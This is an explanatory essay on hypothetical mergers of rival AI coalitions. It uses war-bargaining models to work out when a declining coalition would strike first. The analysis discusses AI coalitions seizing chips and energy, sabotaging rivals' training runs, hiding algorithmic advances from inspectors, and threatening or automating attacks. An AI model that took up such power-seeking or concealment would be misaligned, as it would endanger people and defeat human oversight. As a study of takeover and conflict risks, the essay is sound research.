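# Preventive action by AI coalitions when relative power shifts quickly before a merger

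## What it would mean for AI coalitions to merge, and why timing matters

A merger of AI coalitions is a hypothetical way for advanced AI systems with different goals to end their rivalry. A coalition is a group of AI systems, with or without human partners, that acts together towards agreed goals. When coalitions merge, they replace themselves with one agent, or hand their resources to one, and that agent pursues a compromise between their goals. Each side's goals have a weight in the compromise, which is their share of influence over what the merged agent does. People who have written about such deals generally expect the weights to follow relative power. Timing therefore matters a great deal, because a coalition that expects to weaken can expect better terms now than later, and may have a reason to use force while it can.

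Today's AI systems do not merge in this sense. Agents built on current models can work in teams, but their developers and users choose the goals. Engineers use the term "model merging" for averaging the internal parameters of two neural networks, which combines their skills but involves no bargain between them. A merger of coalitions would require AI systems that have their own goals, control large resources and can strike deals, and some critics doubt that even such systems could merge.

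### How a merger would work

The two coalitions first bargain over how much weight each side's goals will get. They then build a successor, an AI whose goals combine theirs in the agreed proportion. Each side inspects the successor to check that it has those goals and no hidden loyalty to the other side. Both then hand over their computing hardware, money, information and any weapons. The completion time is the time from the agreement to the point when neither side can back out. During that time, either coalition can still walk away or attack.

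This picture goes back to a message that Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, sent to an internet mailing list in July 2008. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started from two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows what the other knows. If they merge, they escape some of this but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run a firm pursue their own ends instead of the firm's. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without paying agency costs for ever after. They would create a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and physical assets to it. A utility function assigns each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it. If the two originals have utility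 functions U_A and U_B, the third AI maximises

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w lies between 0 and 1. (Where the originals also disagree about the facts, Dai would average their beliefs in a similar way.) The originals need to check the new AI only once, while they are building it. Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an AI that already exists is running.

Dai concluded from this that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. AIs that cannot build a joint successor might achieve nearly the same result by modifying themselves to share one goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify the change. But Dai noted that this process could stall when only two blocs remain, because no third party would be left. Two large coalitions would then be stuck if they could not inspect a successor themselves.

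*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a 2019 forum post, describes two consequences of AIs being able to merge. The first is that they would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. This was a reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care mainly about whether future robots obey the law, because humans can retire in comfort if the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. The second is that a safety method that prevents an AI from merging would probably put it at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets humans shut it down or change it, seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not.

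Such a deal is also called a value handshake. LessWrong's reference entry *Values handshakes* takes its account from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If both AIs agree that the first would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they can skip the war and rewrite themselves as one AI that aims for a 60–40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks. They then avoid the risk of annihilation and don't waste resources on arms. They also avoid a victory so costly that a third party could defeat the winner, and whatever a losing superintelligence might do out of spite or desperation. The merged AI would also do better than two AIs that each took half the universe, because it could put every resource to its best use.

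Alexander's mix and Dai's formula differ slightly. Suppose paperclips and thumbtacks take the same resources to make, and each AI values every additional item as much as the last. An agent that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks would then make only paperclips. To get a true 60–40 outcome, the two sides would need another rule, such as a division of resources or a lottery over whose goal prevails. They would also have to agree on how to scale their utility functions, which have no common unit. A side's weight therefore means the share of influence its goals end up with, whatever formula produces it.

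### Why power would set the weights

Alexander's 60–40 figure assumes that either side can refuse the merger and fight. A side's war value is what it can expect from fighting now, which is its chance of winning minus its losses from fighting, both measured as shares of what is at stake. A coalition has no reason to accept a weight below its war value. Because both sides would lose something by fighting, their war values add up to less than the whole, so some range of weights leaves both better off than fighting. Relative power sets the ends of that range, and bargaining determines where in it the two sides settle.

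A weak side can improve its terms by making a fight more damaging to its opponent. In Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a young superintelligence works out that a much older one will almost certainly destroy it. It has no hope of winning, but it considers spending thousands of years building weapons that would do immense damage to the older one, so that it can negotiate a conditional surrender. The threat lowers the older one's war value and so raises the share it would give up to avoid a fight.

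Suppose a coalition is ahead today but is growing more slowly than its rival. It is the declining side, though it may still be growing in absolute terms, and its rival is the rising side. The declining side would have a 70 percent chance of winning a fight today, but only a 40 percent chance in a year, after its rival has overtaken it. This 30-point fall is the power shift. Suppose also that a fight would cause each side losses equivalent to 10 percent of what is at stake.

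| | Today | In a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining side's war value | 60% | 30% |
| Rising side's war value | 20% | 50% |
| Weights for the declining side that both prefer to fighting | 60–80% | 30–50% |

A merger halfway along the range gives the declining side's goals a weight of 70 percent if it happens today and 40 percent if it happens in a year, even though neither coalition's goals change in the meantime. If the merged agent then controls most of what happens, the choice of date alone shifts almost a third of the influence over the future from one side's goals to the other's.

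### The commitment problem

The two sides could try to agree today on the weights for a merger next year. The rising side has good reason to be generous, since it would probably lose a fight now. Suppose it promises the declining side 65 percent, leaving 35 for itself. Both sides prefer that to fighting today, which would bring the declining side 60 percent and the rising side 20. But in a year, the rising side could get 50 percent by fighting, so it will ask for new terms, and the declining side will have to give way. Because the declining side can foresee this, it expects at most 50 percent from waiting. It will therefore fight now if it cares little about the intervening year compared with everything that follows.

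This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it. The idea comes from the study of war between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders ever fight, since war is destructive and some settlement should leave both sides better off. His two main answers were that states hide their strength and resolve and have reasons to lie about them, and that states cannot always bind themselves to keep a bargain.

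The second answer matters more for AI coalitions, because it does not depend on anyone being mistaken or malicious. In Fearon's model of preventive war, both states agree about who is stronger now and who will be stronger later, and they understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear a later attack. So better forecasting, which many people expect of advanced AI and which Alexander's handshake relies on, would not remove the problem, and it might make the declining side surer of what it stands to lose.

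The commitment problem hurts the rising side too. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to guarantee that it will not exploit its future position, and the declining state would like to accept, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once power has shifted.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell found the same mechanism in preventive wars, coups and long civil wars. Two parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to lock in a share, but doing so destroys part of the stream, and the share each could lock in changes over time. The temporarily weak party has to offer the stronger one enough to keep it from fighting, but that requires concessions that will continue after the weak party no longer needs to make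 them. If the shift in power is large and fast enough relative to what a peaceful deal would save, no promise the weak party can credibly make will prevent the stronger one from using force.

Rival AI coalitions would plausibly meet all of these conditions until they merge. Completing the merger removes the first condition, because the successor then holds the resources and neither side can reopen the terms. The danger therefore comes before the merger is complete.

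States that break treaties risk losing trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasoning to countries racing to build superintelligence, argues that this deterrent could disappear. A country whose AI gave it overwhelming superiority could ignore anyone who wanted to punish it, so its rivals would have little reason to trust its earlier promises. The same would be true of an AI coalition that expected to become far more powerful than the others.

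### Preventive and pre-emptive action

Political scientists distinguish two reasons for striking first, though everyday usage treats them as the same. A side acts preventively when it expects its position to get worse, and pre-emptively when it believes an attack is imminent. According to Jack Levy's *Preventive War*, states that pre-empt do not want a war but believe one is coming and hope to gain from moving first, while states that act preventively want a fight in the short term to avoid the risk of a worse one later. A coalition that attacks its rival's data centres because the rival will be twice as strong next year is acting preventively. If it attacks because it has seen signs that the rival will cut its power supply tonight, it is acting pre-emptively.

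The labels are not always reliable. The essay on superintelligence and war calls its scenario "pre-emptive", although by Levy's definition a country that attacks to stop a rival from pulling ahead is acting preventively. The two motives can also reinforce each other, because once one coalition has a preventive reason to strike, the other has grounds to expect an attack and may try to strike first.

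Levy reserves "preventive war" for military force and treats covert action, arms build-ups and new alliances as other ways to prevent a decline. The broader term "preventive action" is more useful for AI coalitions, because much of what they could do would fall short of open war. The declining side might seize resources, such as chips, energy supplies or control over institutions, to increase its power before it loses its advantage. It might sabotage its rival, for instance by corrupting a training run, to slow the rival's growth. Or it might threaten to strike unless the rival agrees to an early merger at today's weights. If the threat works, the declining side gets what it would have fought for, and nothing is destroyed. But both sides must be able to complete the merger before the shift in power makes the threat no longer credible. The declining side may have reason to act even if its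 rival will not overtake it. Levy points out that even a limited shift reduces a stronger state's bargaining leverage and can trigger a military response.

This reasoning applies whichever coalition has the better goals. One may be aligned with human interests, meaning its AI systems reliably pursue what is good for people, perhaps with governments or companies as partners, while the other pursues something people would find worthless or terrible. The weights then determine how much of the future serves human ends. Either coalition could be the one in decline, so the aligned side could be as tempted to strike as its rival. An aligned side may also have a weaker bargaining position than its strength suggests. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a written scenario, two misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out conflict with an aligned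 one but still get three-quarters of space, partly because the aligned AI is strongly averse to the death and destruction a fight would cause.

No AI coalitions of this kind exist, so all the evidence about them is indirect. Formal models of war show what would follow from stated assumptions, and laboratory experiments show how people behave when their bargaining power is about to fall. Researchers can put language models in similar positions, though a model playing a short game has little at stake. The histories of states and firms involve real stakes, but not AI coalitions. Scenarios written about AI coalitions show only what their authors find plausible.

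## When a declining side gains by striking first

Whether a coalition that expects to weaken gains by fighting depends on how far its power will fall, how much damage a fight would do, how much its rival can offer in the meantime and how much both sides care about the future. Political scientists built models of these trade-offs for states, but the algebra applies to any two parties that can fight or bargain and have nobody above them to enforce a deal.

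### Bargaining at a single date

Suppose two coalitions settle everything at one moment, and the declining side would win a fight with probability p. Whoever wins, fighting would cause losses of c_D for the declining side and c_R for the rising side, both measured as shares of the stake. The declining side's war value is p − c_D, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. The rising side's war value is 1 − p − c_R, so it prefers peace as long as the declining side takes less than p + c_R. Both sides therefore prefer peace when the declining side's share is between p − c_D and p + c_R. The width of this bargaining range is c_D + c_R, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

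Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. But if each is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and no split will satisfy both. Full information matters because two sides that agree on the odds cannot both be so optimistic.

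Fearon also assumed that neither side likes gambling and that the sides can divide the stake finely. Powell later argued that the range exists even without these two assumptions. Two sides fighting over something indivisible could instead hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result, so the apparent problem of dividing the stake is really a problem of commitment.

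According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025), the field's widely used textbooks have replaced the older picture of war as states seeking victory with a view of war as a failed bargain. That view implies that two AI coalitions that agree on the odds and can make binding deals should never fight.

### Adding a later date

Preventive action becomes possible when relative power will shift and the two sides cannot commit to future terms. Let 1 be the value of everything the rising side can hand over before the shift, such as a year's use of all the disputed resources. Let w be the value, on the same scale, of everything the two sides will settle afterwards. The full stake is then 1 + w.

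If the declining side fights now, it has a chance p of winning everything, now and later. Counting its cost as a share of the full stake, fighting is worth

(p − c_D) × (1 + w)

If it waits, its chance of winning falls to p − Δ. Suppose the rising side can then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It will offer only the declining side's new war value, p − Δ − c_D, and keep everything that the two sides save by not fighting. (This assumes that p − Δ is still larger than c_D. Otherwise the rising side need offer nothing.) To prevent an attack today, the rising side can give up the whole of the present stake, but no more than that. Waiting is therefore worth at most

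1 + w × (p − Δ − c_D)

The declining side strikes if fighting is worth more than waiting. The terms wp and wc_D appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

wΔ > 1 − p + c_D

The left side is what the declining side loses later by letting its power fall. The right side is the most the rising side can offer it to wait. If the declining side receives the whole present stake, it gets 1 instead of the p − c_D it could expect from fighting, a gain of 1 − p + c_D. A stronger declining side is harder to persuade to wait, because it could expect to win most of the present stake by fighting.

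A declining side can gain by striking first largely because the other side can offer it only so much in the present. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives an example from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups. A poor majority in power wants to stop the rich from staging a coup during an economic crisis. It can cut taxes, but not below zero, and one period of low taxes may be worth less to the rich than a coup. Low taxes for years might be enough, but the poor cannot commit to keeping them low, so the rich stage a coup while they can.

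### How Fearon's and Powell's versions differ

In Fearon's model, a rising state makes a demand in every period, for ever, and the declining state either accepts or fights. Each period is worth δ times the one before it, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B × (1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c_B is the declining state's cost of war. This is the strike condition in other symbols, with w = δ/(1 − δ) and c_D = c_B(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the future is worth nine times the present.

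Fearon and Powell treat the costs of war differently. Fearon assumes a fixed cost, which becomes a smaller share of the stake as states grow more patient. Discussing a related model of Fearon's, Powell pointed out that this makes the cost almost negligible for very patient states. He preferred to assume that war destroys a fraction of whatever is at stake. This seems the better assumption for AI coalitions, since a war that ruined computing hardware or killed people could reduce what the winner gets for a very long time.

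Powell's 2006 article differs from Fearon's in a more important way. The declining state makes the offers, so it gives the rising state only that state's war value and keeps the savings from peace. In the notation used here, its later share is p − Δ + c_R instead of p − Δ − c_D, and it strikes if

w × (Δ − c_D − c_R) > 1 − p + c_D

However much the future is worth, the declining side now has no reason to strike unless the power shift is larger than the two sides' combined losses from war. For very patient states, Powell's condition for striking is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stake that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the stake, that chance must fall by more than 25 percentage points.

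Powell's 2004 article proves that whenever the shift in what one party could seize by force exceeds what peace would save, every equilibrium involves some waste. First-strike advantages can have this effect even when neither side is growing, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to attack first. The waste can also be nonviolent. In Rui de Figueiredo's model of party politics, which Powell also covers, a party that rarely wins office protects its policies with cumbersome legal procedures while it can, although everyone would be better off with flexible ones. A declining AI coalition might similarly write its goals into institutions that are hard to change.

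### An illustration with computing power

Suppose the declining side has 60 units of computing power and doubles them every 12 months, while the rising side has 40 units and doubles them every 4 months. Each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stake by fighting. These numbers are illustrative. Real power would also depend on software, weapons, energy and allies.

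The rising side catches up after about three and a half months. After 12 months it has 320 units and the declining side has 120, so the declining side's chance of winning has fallen from 0.60 to about 0.27. The power shift is about 0.33, and the right side of the strike condition is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.5. If the rising side keeps the later savings from peace, the declining side strikes once w exceeds about 1.5.

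Suppose w is 10, so the full stake is 11. Fighting now is worth 5.5 to the declining side and 3.3 to the rising side. Waiting is worth at most 2.7 to the declining side, even if the rising side hands over everything it can during the year. Both would do better with a permanent 60–40 split than by fighting now, since it would give them 6.6 and 4.4. But after a year the rising side could expect to get 63 percent of the remaining stake by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 40 percent.

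In the next table, only the rising side's growth rate varies. The last two columns give the value of w above which the declining side prefers striking now to waiting 12 months.

| Rising side doubles every | Declining side's chance of winning after 12 months | Strikes if the rising side keeps the later savings | Strikes if the declining side keeps them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 0.16 | w above 1.1 | w above 2.1 |
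| 4 months | 0.27 | w above 1.5 | w above 3.9 |
| 6 months | 0.43 | w above 2.9 | at no value of w |
| 9 months | 0.54 | w above 8.8 | at no value of w |

In the last row, the declining side may have reason to strike even though it is still ahead after a year, with 120 units to 101.

More frequent talks would not solve the problem. Even if the two sides renegotiated every month, the rising side could not hand over more than a year's worth of resources in a year, or credibly promise to accept less after the shift than it could then take by force. A shift counts as fast here if it is large compared with what the rising side can hand over while it happens.

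### Contests over the long-run future

For most disputes between states, w is hard to estimate but not enormous. Leaders care about the next few decades, but they also place considerable value on a generous settlement today. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) begins with a two-period model in which the second period counts for no more than the first. In that model, the declining state attacks only if the rising state's chance of winning will more than double. By this standard, the coalitions in the compute example would stay at peace, because the rising side's chance increases only from 0.40 to 0.73.

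AI coalitions might be competing to decide how most resources are used for centuries, or to settle other star systems. A year's use of today's data centres would be a tiny part of that stake. A coalition that cares as much about resources in the distant future as about resources now would have a w in the thousands or far higher. Its rival then could not compensate it for a loss of power, even by giving it everything available now.

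With stakes like these, the speed of the shift also matters much less. When the rising side doubles every six months, the declining side's chance falls by only 17 points in a year, which is why this case looks safe in the last column of the table. The fall passes 20 points, the combined cost of war, after about 14 months. When the rising side doubles every nine months, the same fall takes about three and a half years. That difference matters little to a declining side that is thinking about centuries. If both sides keep growing exponentially, any lasting difference in growth rates will eventually give the faster side almost all the power. A slow shift is still safer in practice, because it leaves more time for forecasts to change and for the sides to find a way to bind themselves, perhaps by merging.

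When w is very large, the result depends mostly on who would keep the later savings from peace. If the rising side would keep them all, almost any foreseeable decline makes a strike worthwhile. With w at 1,000 in the compute example, a fall of 0.05 percentage points is enough. That prediction is hard to believe, which suggests that the assumption is too harsh. The fall must be more than 10 points if the two sides would split the savings evenly, and more than 20 if the declining side would keep them all. The 33-point fall in the original example is large enough in all three cases.

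High costs of war deter a strike only if the declining side expects to share in what is saved by avoiding war. Suppose a fight would cost each side 0.3 of the stake instead of 0.1. If the declining side could secure the best possible terms after a year, it would wait, because waiting would get it 57 percent and it could expect 30 percent from fighting now. But if the rising side could dictate terms, it would not need to offer anything, because its weakened rival would no longer gain by fighting. The declining side would therefore strike now for its 30 percent as long as w was above about 2.3.

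According to Fearon, the declining side would not need to attack now if it could commit itself to fighting later rather than accepting harsher terms, because its bargaining power would not fall. An AI system might find this easier than a government does, if it could alter its own goals or decision rules in a way that its rival could inspect. But the commitment can secure only a limited share. In the compute example, with costs back at 0.1, the rising side could expect about 63 percent from fighting after a year, so it would rather face a war than leave its rival more than about 37 percent, which is less than the 50 percent the declining side could expect from a war today.

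### Power that the rising side could choose not to build

So far we have assumed that both sides can foresee the shift in power but neither can change it. But a coalition usually grows because it chooses to build data centres, train new systems or recruit partners, and it could choose to do less of this. Fearon noted that a rising state might have reason to give up or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid being attacked by its rival, and Chadefaux turned this idea into a formal result.

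In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain over a territory and a separate stock of military resources. The division of these resources determines who would win a war in the next period. If the states can trade them freely, no equilibrium ends in war, however large or fast the original shift would have been. The rising state gives up enough strength now that it won't be able to demand much more later, so the declining state doesn't have to trust it to keep a promise.

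In the compute example with w at 10, the declining side would be willing to wait if its chance of winning fell by no more than 5 points. The rising side would have to limit itself to about 98 units after a year instead of 320, and also hand over the present stake. Even so, its share would be worth about 5.5, compared with 3.3 from fighting.

AI coalitions could make such a deal by destroying or transferring chips, which a rival might be able to count. Know-how is harder to give up. Chadefaux mentions training, morale and knowledge as sources of strength that states usually cannot transfer. He thinks this is less of a problem than it looks, because such assets are worth little without material ones. The same is partly true of AI, since a better training method is of little use without hardware. A coalition could also narrow the gap by sharing a discovery with its rival instead of giving it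 up.

A more serious difficulty is that giving up chips does not change the rising side's growth rate. If it cut back from 320 units to 98 and kept doubling every four months, it would be back at 320 in about seven months. The declining side would need a lasting limit on growth, which is again a promise about the future, unless the rising side also gives up the factories, energy supplies or research capacity behind its growth. Chadefaux considers a similar objection about economic growth and agrees that a country such as China might be unwilling to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours.

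This willingness becomes crucial when the same resources provide both power and what the sides want. In a 1996 paper, Fearon studied states that bargain over territory that also makes its owner stronger. As Powell explains, they avoid war if each small concession shifts power only a little, because the weakening side can give way in small steps. War becomes possible if one concession causes a sudden jump in power, though Powell found that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fraction of the stake. Chadefaux gives the first nuclear weapon as an example of a capability that a state cannot acquire gradually. For an AI coalition, the first system that could reliably disable all of a rival's defences might be another example.

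Chadefaux added that Fearon's peaceful result depends on both sides being equally patient. If the rising side cares much less about the future than the declining side, it will refuse large sacrifices now in return for good terms later, and the declining side may fight. Compute is both a source of power and valuable to almost any AI, so AI coalitions seem closer to this case than to the one in which the sides trade weapons that have no other use. Two coalitions with different goals might well differ in patience too.

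### Hidden and uncertain shifts

Agreements to limit power also require each side to see what the other is building. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) examine states that decide whether to invest in military strength. If the investment is perfectly visible, peace prevails. The rival can threaten preventive war as soon as the build-up begins, so the investor does not attempt a large shift in power, even though one is possible.

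The result changes if a state can build a new capability in secret. It may then be tempted to finish before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building anything. An innocent state can therefore suffer a preventive attack because it cannot prove that it is building nothing.

The strike condition gives a rough idea of how much suspicion is enough to make striking worthwhile. Suppose the declining side in the compute example assigns some probability to its rival having a secret programme that will shift power by 33 points, and expects no change otherwise. The expected shift is this probability multiplied by 0.33. If w is 10 and the rising side keeps the later savings, the declining side strikes once the probability is above about 15 percent. With a larger w, a much lower probability would be enough. AI coalitions would find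 it difficult to hide large data centres, but they could keep a better algorithm secret until they used it. An offer to open everything to inspection would help only if the inspectors could recognise an important discovery.

Uncertainty can also favour peace. Most models assume that both sides know exactly how power will change. *Peaceful Uncertainty* instead models states that estimate future shifts from their own and their rivals' past and present capabilities, and keep updating these estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard models predict, and tests on data about interstate wars support it. A sudden advantage for one side is therefore less dangerous if nobody is sure that it will last.

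In the compute example, if the declining side thinks its rival is equally likely to keep doubling every four months or to slow to its own pace, the expected shift halves, and w must be above about 3.1 instead of 1.5 to justify a strike. A halved shift still justifies a strike when the long-run future is at stake. Doubt about whether a visible lead will last gives the declining side a reason to wait, but it has a reason to attack if it is unsure what its rival is hiding.

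### Windows that close, gambles and wars that settle nothing

A strike takes time to prepare, so a side deciding whether to attack has to consider its odds on the day it would be ready. If the declining side in the compute example needed six months to prepare, its chance of winning would fall from 0.60 to 0.43 in that time. After about 22 months, the chance would be below 0.1, the loss it would suffer by fighting, and it would have nothing to gain from a war. A shift can therefore be so fast that a strike stops being worthwhile before the declining side is ready to launch it. The most dangerous shifts are those that a side can see coming while it is still able to act. Early warning might therefore increase the danger by giving the declining side time to attack.

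Risk aversion makes war less attractive because war is a gamble, unlike a settlement. Fearon noted that it widens the bargaining range, and that risk-averse sides would prefer some settlement even if war cost nothing. But risk aversion does not always stop a declining side from striking first. Suppose that side's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that a quarter of the stake gives it half the satisfaction of the whole. Its chance of winning is 0.60 today, and fighting would reduce its satisfaction by 0.1 units, so it can expect 0.5 from a fight. If it could secure the best terms its rival would accept after a year, it would get about 37 percent of the stake, for a satisfaction of 0.61, so it would wait. If its rival could dictate terms, it would get only about 3 percent, because a risk-averse party will accept very little to avoid a fight it would probably lose. Expecting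 this, it would strike now.

AI coalitions could be risk-neutral or risk-averse. One that wants as many paperclips as possible would value the last galaxy as much as the first, so it would be risk-neutral. One whose goals need only modest resources would be risk-averse, because it would lose a great deal if a gamble failed and gain little if it succeeded. It would also be fairly easy to satisfy if it could trust its rival to leave it a small share permanently.

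Powell describes a separate motive for war that requires no shift in power. If two sides must keep spending on defence to deter each other, one may decide that fighting a single war would be cheaper than deterring the other forever. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanent readiness against the Soviet Union might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best available moment. Two AI coalitions that each used a large part of their compute to watch the other would have a similar reason to end the rivalry, by force or by agreement.

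The calculations so far assume that the result of a war is permanent. Suppose instead that it lasts only with probability λ, and that otherwise the declining side ends up later in the same weak position it would have reached by waiting. The strike condition becomes λwΔ > 1 − p + c_D. With λ at one half, the threshold for w in the compute example rises from 1.5 to about 3.1. With w at 10, a λ of about 15 percent would be enough to justify the attack. A raid that destroyed a rival's chips but left its models, designs and human partners intact would probably have a low λ, because the rival could rebuild and would know to expect another attack. To raise λ, the declining side would have to destroy or take control of the rival's means of recovery. An attack on that scale would be more likely to bring full retaliation, which raises c_D.

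## Whether an early merger removes the reason to strike

The rising side in the compute example cannot bind itself to a permanent 60–40 split, because it will ask for more once it is stronger. If the two coalitions merge today, the rising side will no longer exist as a separate party that could ask for more next year. The successor will have no reason to change the weights, since adopting other goals would work against the compromise it wants. A merger is therefore a commitment device, a way for a party to bind its future self that others can believe.

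Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni describe a merger in which artificial general intelligences (AGIs) commit to a treaty by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out (*When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, in the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*). The handover to the successor has to be complete, because if the rising side keeps a hidden data centre or a spare copy of itself, it can come back as a rival and reopen the terms.

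### Why the rising side would agree early

Suppose that the two sides could merge at once and that almost everything they care about lies in the future. Today, both sides would prefer a merger to war if it gave the declining side any weight between 50 and 70 percent. In a year, that range will be 17 to 37 percent, so the rising side would much rather wait. It will merge now only if it believes that the declining side will otherwise attack, because a war today would bring the rising side just 30 percent.

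In this example, the declining side can credibly threaten to attack if its rival insists on waiting, because it can expect 50 percent from fighting now and at most 37 percent from a merger in a year. The rival does better by agreeing to merge now. If the rising side doubled every six months instead of every four, the declining side could still hope for up to 53 percent after a year, and it might accept the delay. So if a binding merger is available at once, a fast power shift should lead to an early merger rather than a war.

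The rising side could still try to stall. The declining side loses about 3 points from the first month's delay, far less than it would lose in a war, so it has little reason to fight over that. But after a year of such delays it will have lost 33 points. To prevent this, it could commit in advance to striking if the merger misses a deadline. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems might bind themselves when no single one dominates. One is an automatic device, such as the Soviet system presumably meant to ensure nuclear retaliation with minimal human intervention. An opponent can easily understand a simple device, and Leskelä thinks such devices are better suited to threats than to complicated agreements. But they are inflexible, and unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons. A coalition with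 an automatic deadline could start a war over a delay that nobody intended.

If the rising side isn't sure that it will rise, it has a reason to merge early besides avoiding conflict. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) points out that some deals, like insurance against lightning, benefit both sides only while the outcome is unknown. Suppose two equal coalitions each expect to end up with either 80 or 20 percent of the power, with even odds. If their satisfaction rises with the square root of their share, both prefer a guaranteed half of the power to this gamble. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it will no longer want the deal. Risk-neutral coalitions would gain nothing from the insurance and would merge early only to avoid the costs of conflict.

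*freeing thucydides*, a speculative forum post about rival powers with advanced AI, says their competition could end either with one power outgrowing all the others or with the rivals using AIs to negotiate a permanent surrender of their military power. The post predicts that any power close to a decisive advantage would put pressure on the rest to negotiate, or to threaten, while they still can. One reader objected that the same pressure could end in war, and that the argument needs to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the risk of one side taking everything. Whether the pressure leads to war depends partly on how long a merger takes.

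### How long a merger can take

Let T be the completion time and p_T the declining side's chance of winning a war just before completion. The rising side's war value at that point is 1 − p_T − c_R, so it would rather fight than leave its rival more than p_T + c_R. The declining side can therefore count on at most p_T + c_R, whatever its rival promises today. It strikes now if

p − c_D > p_T + c_R

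which is the same as

p − p_T > c_D + c_R

An agreement to merge can therefore prevent a war only if the shift in power during the completion time, T, is no larger than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. This is the strike condition for a very large future stake, on the terms most favourable to the declining side, with T as the period.

The next table applies it to the compute example, where the combined losses are 0.20. The last column gives the weights that the declining side prefers to fighting now and that the rising side would still honour just before completion.

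| Completion time | Declining side's chance of winning at completion | Power shift | Workable weights for the declining side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 0.60 | 0 | 50–70% |
| 2 months | 0.54 | 0.06 | 50–64% |
| 4 months | 0.49 | 0.11 | 50–59% |
| 6 months | 0.43 | 0.17 | 50–53% |
| 12 months | 0.27 | 0.33 | none |

In an illustrative calculation with invented growth rates and losses, a merger removes the reason to strike only if it takes less than about seven months. If each side lost 0.2 from a war instead of 0.1, the limit would be about 15 months. Nobody knows how long a real merger would take. Even when a merger removes the reason to strike, a longer completion time lowers the highest weight the declining side can get.

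Seven months is also a generous limit, because it assumes that the rising side will honour any agreed weight that it wouldn't fight to change. It might instead refuse to finish the merger and make its rival choose between war and worse terms. After four months, the declining side's war value has fallen to 39 percent, so it would accept much less than it was promised. If the two sides would then split the savings from peace evenly, the declining side could count on only 49 percent, which is less than the 50 percent it expects from striking today. That would shorten the limit to about three and a half months. If the rising side could dictate the new terms, the declining side would strike rather than accept any delay in which its power fell.

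### Holding power steady during the merger

If the two sides are about to merge, a limit on the rising side's growth only has to last until the merger is complete. Suppose the rising side agrees to double every six months instead of every four while they build the successor. Even a 12-month merger then removes the reason to strike, if the declining side gets a weight of 50 to 53 percent. The rising side gets at least 47 percent, compared with 30 percent from a war today.

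A full pause would do more. If both sides put all new hardware under joint control and the odds stayed at 60–40, the workable range would remain 50 to 70 percent while the pause lasted. The rising side would also gain nothing by stalling. It could break the pause, but if the declining side noticed within a month, the declining side would have lost only about 3 points and could still strike.

Counting chips would not reveal a secret improvement in software. If the rising side found a way to double what its hardware could do, the odds would move by 17 points and the agreement could survive, but a fourfold improvement would move them by 33 points and the agreement would fail. A pause therefore has to cover research as well as hardware. *freeing thucydides* suggests that rivals could hold the numerical parameters of their AI systems in joint custody, which would at least make it harder for either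 to train a stronger system in secret.

Leskelä describes other arrangements that might hold the rising side to its promises. The coalitions could jointly build an arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than either of them, whose only task would be to judge whether each intends to keep its promises. The arbitrator might serve as the third party that Dai thought would be missing once only two blocs remained. But it is unclear how much more capable than the coalitions it would have to be. Leskelä notes that nobody can predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and that humans mostly do not understand even the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. An arbitrator would also take time to build, and two rivals that could build one they both trusted might do better to begin building the successor instead.

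Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If some systems in one coalition share components or a long history with systems in the other, they may be able to vouch for their own side. Leskelä thinks this depends mostly on how the systems came about, although developers could create such links on purpose. Reputation seems a weaker basis for trust, because an AI that plans to cheat when the stakes are highest has good reason to behave honestly until then, and a merger that settles the long-run future may leave no later partners whose trust the AI would need.

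### Setting the weights

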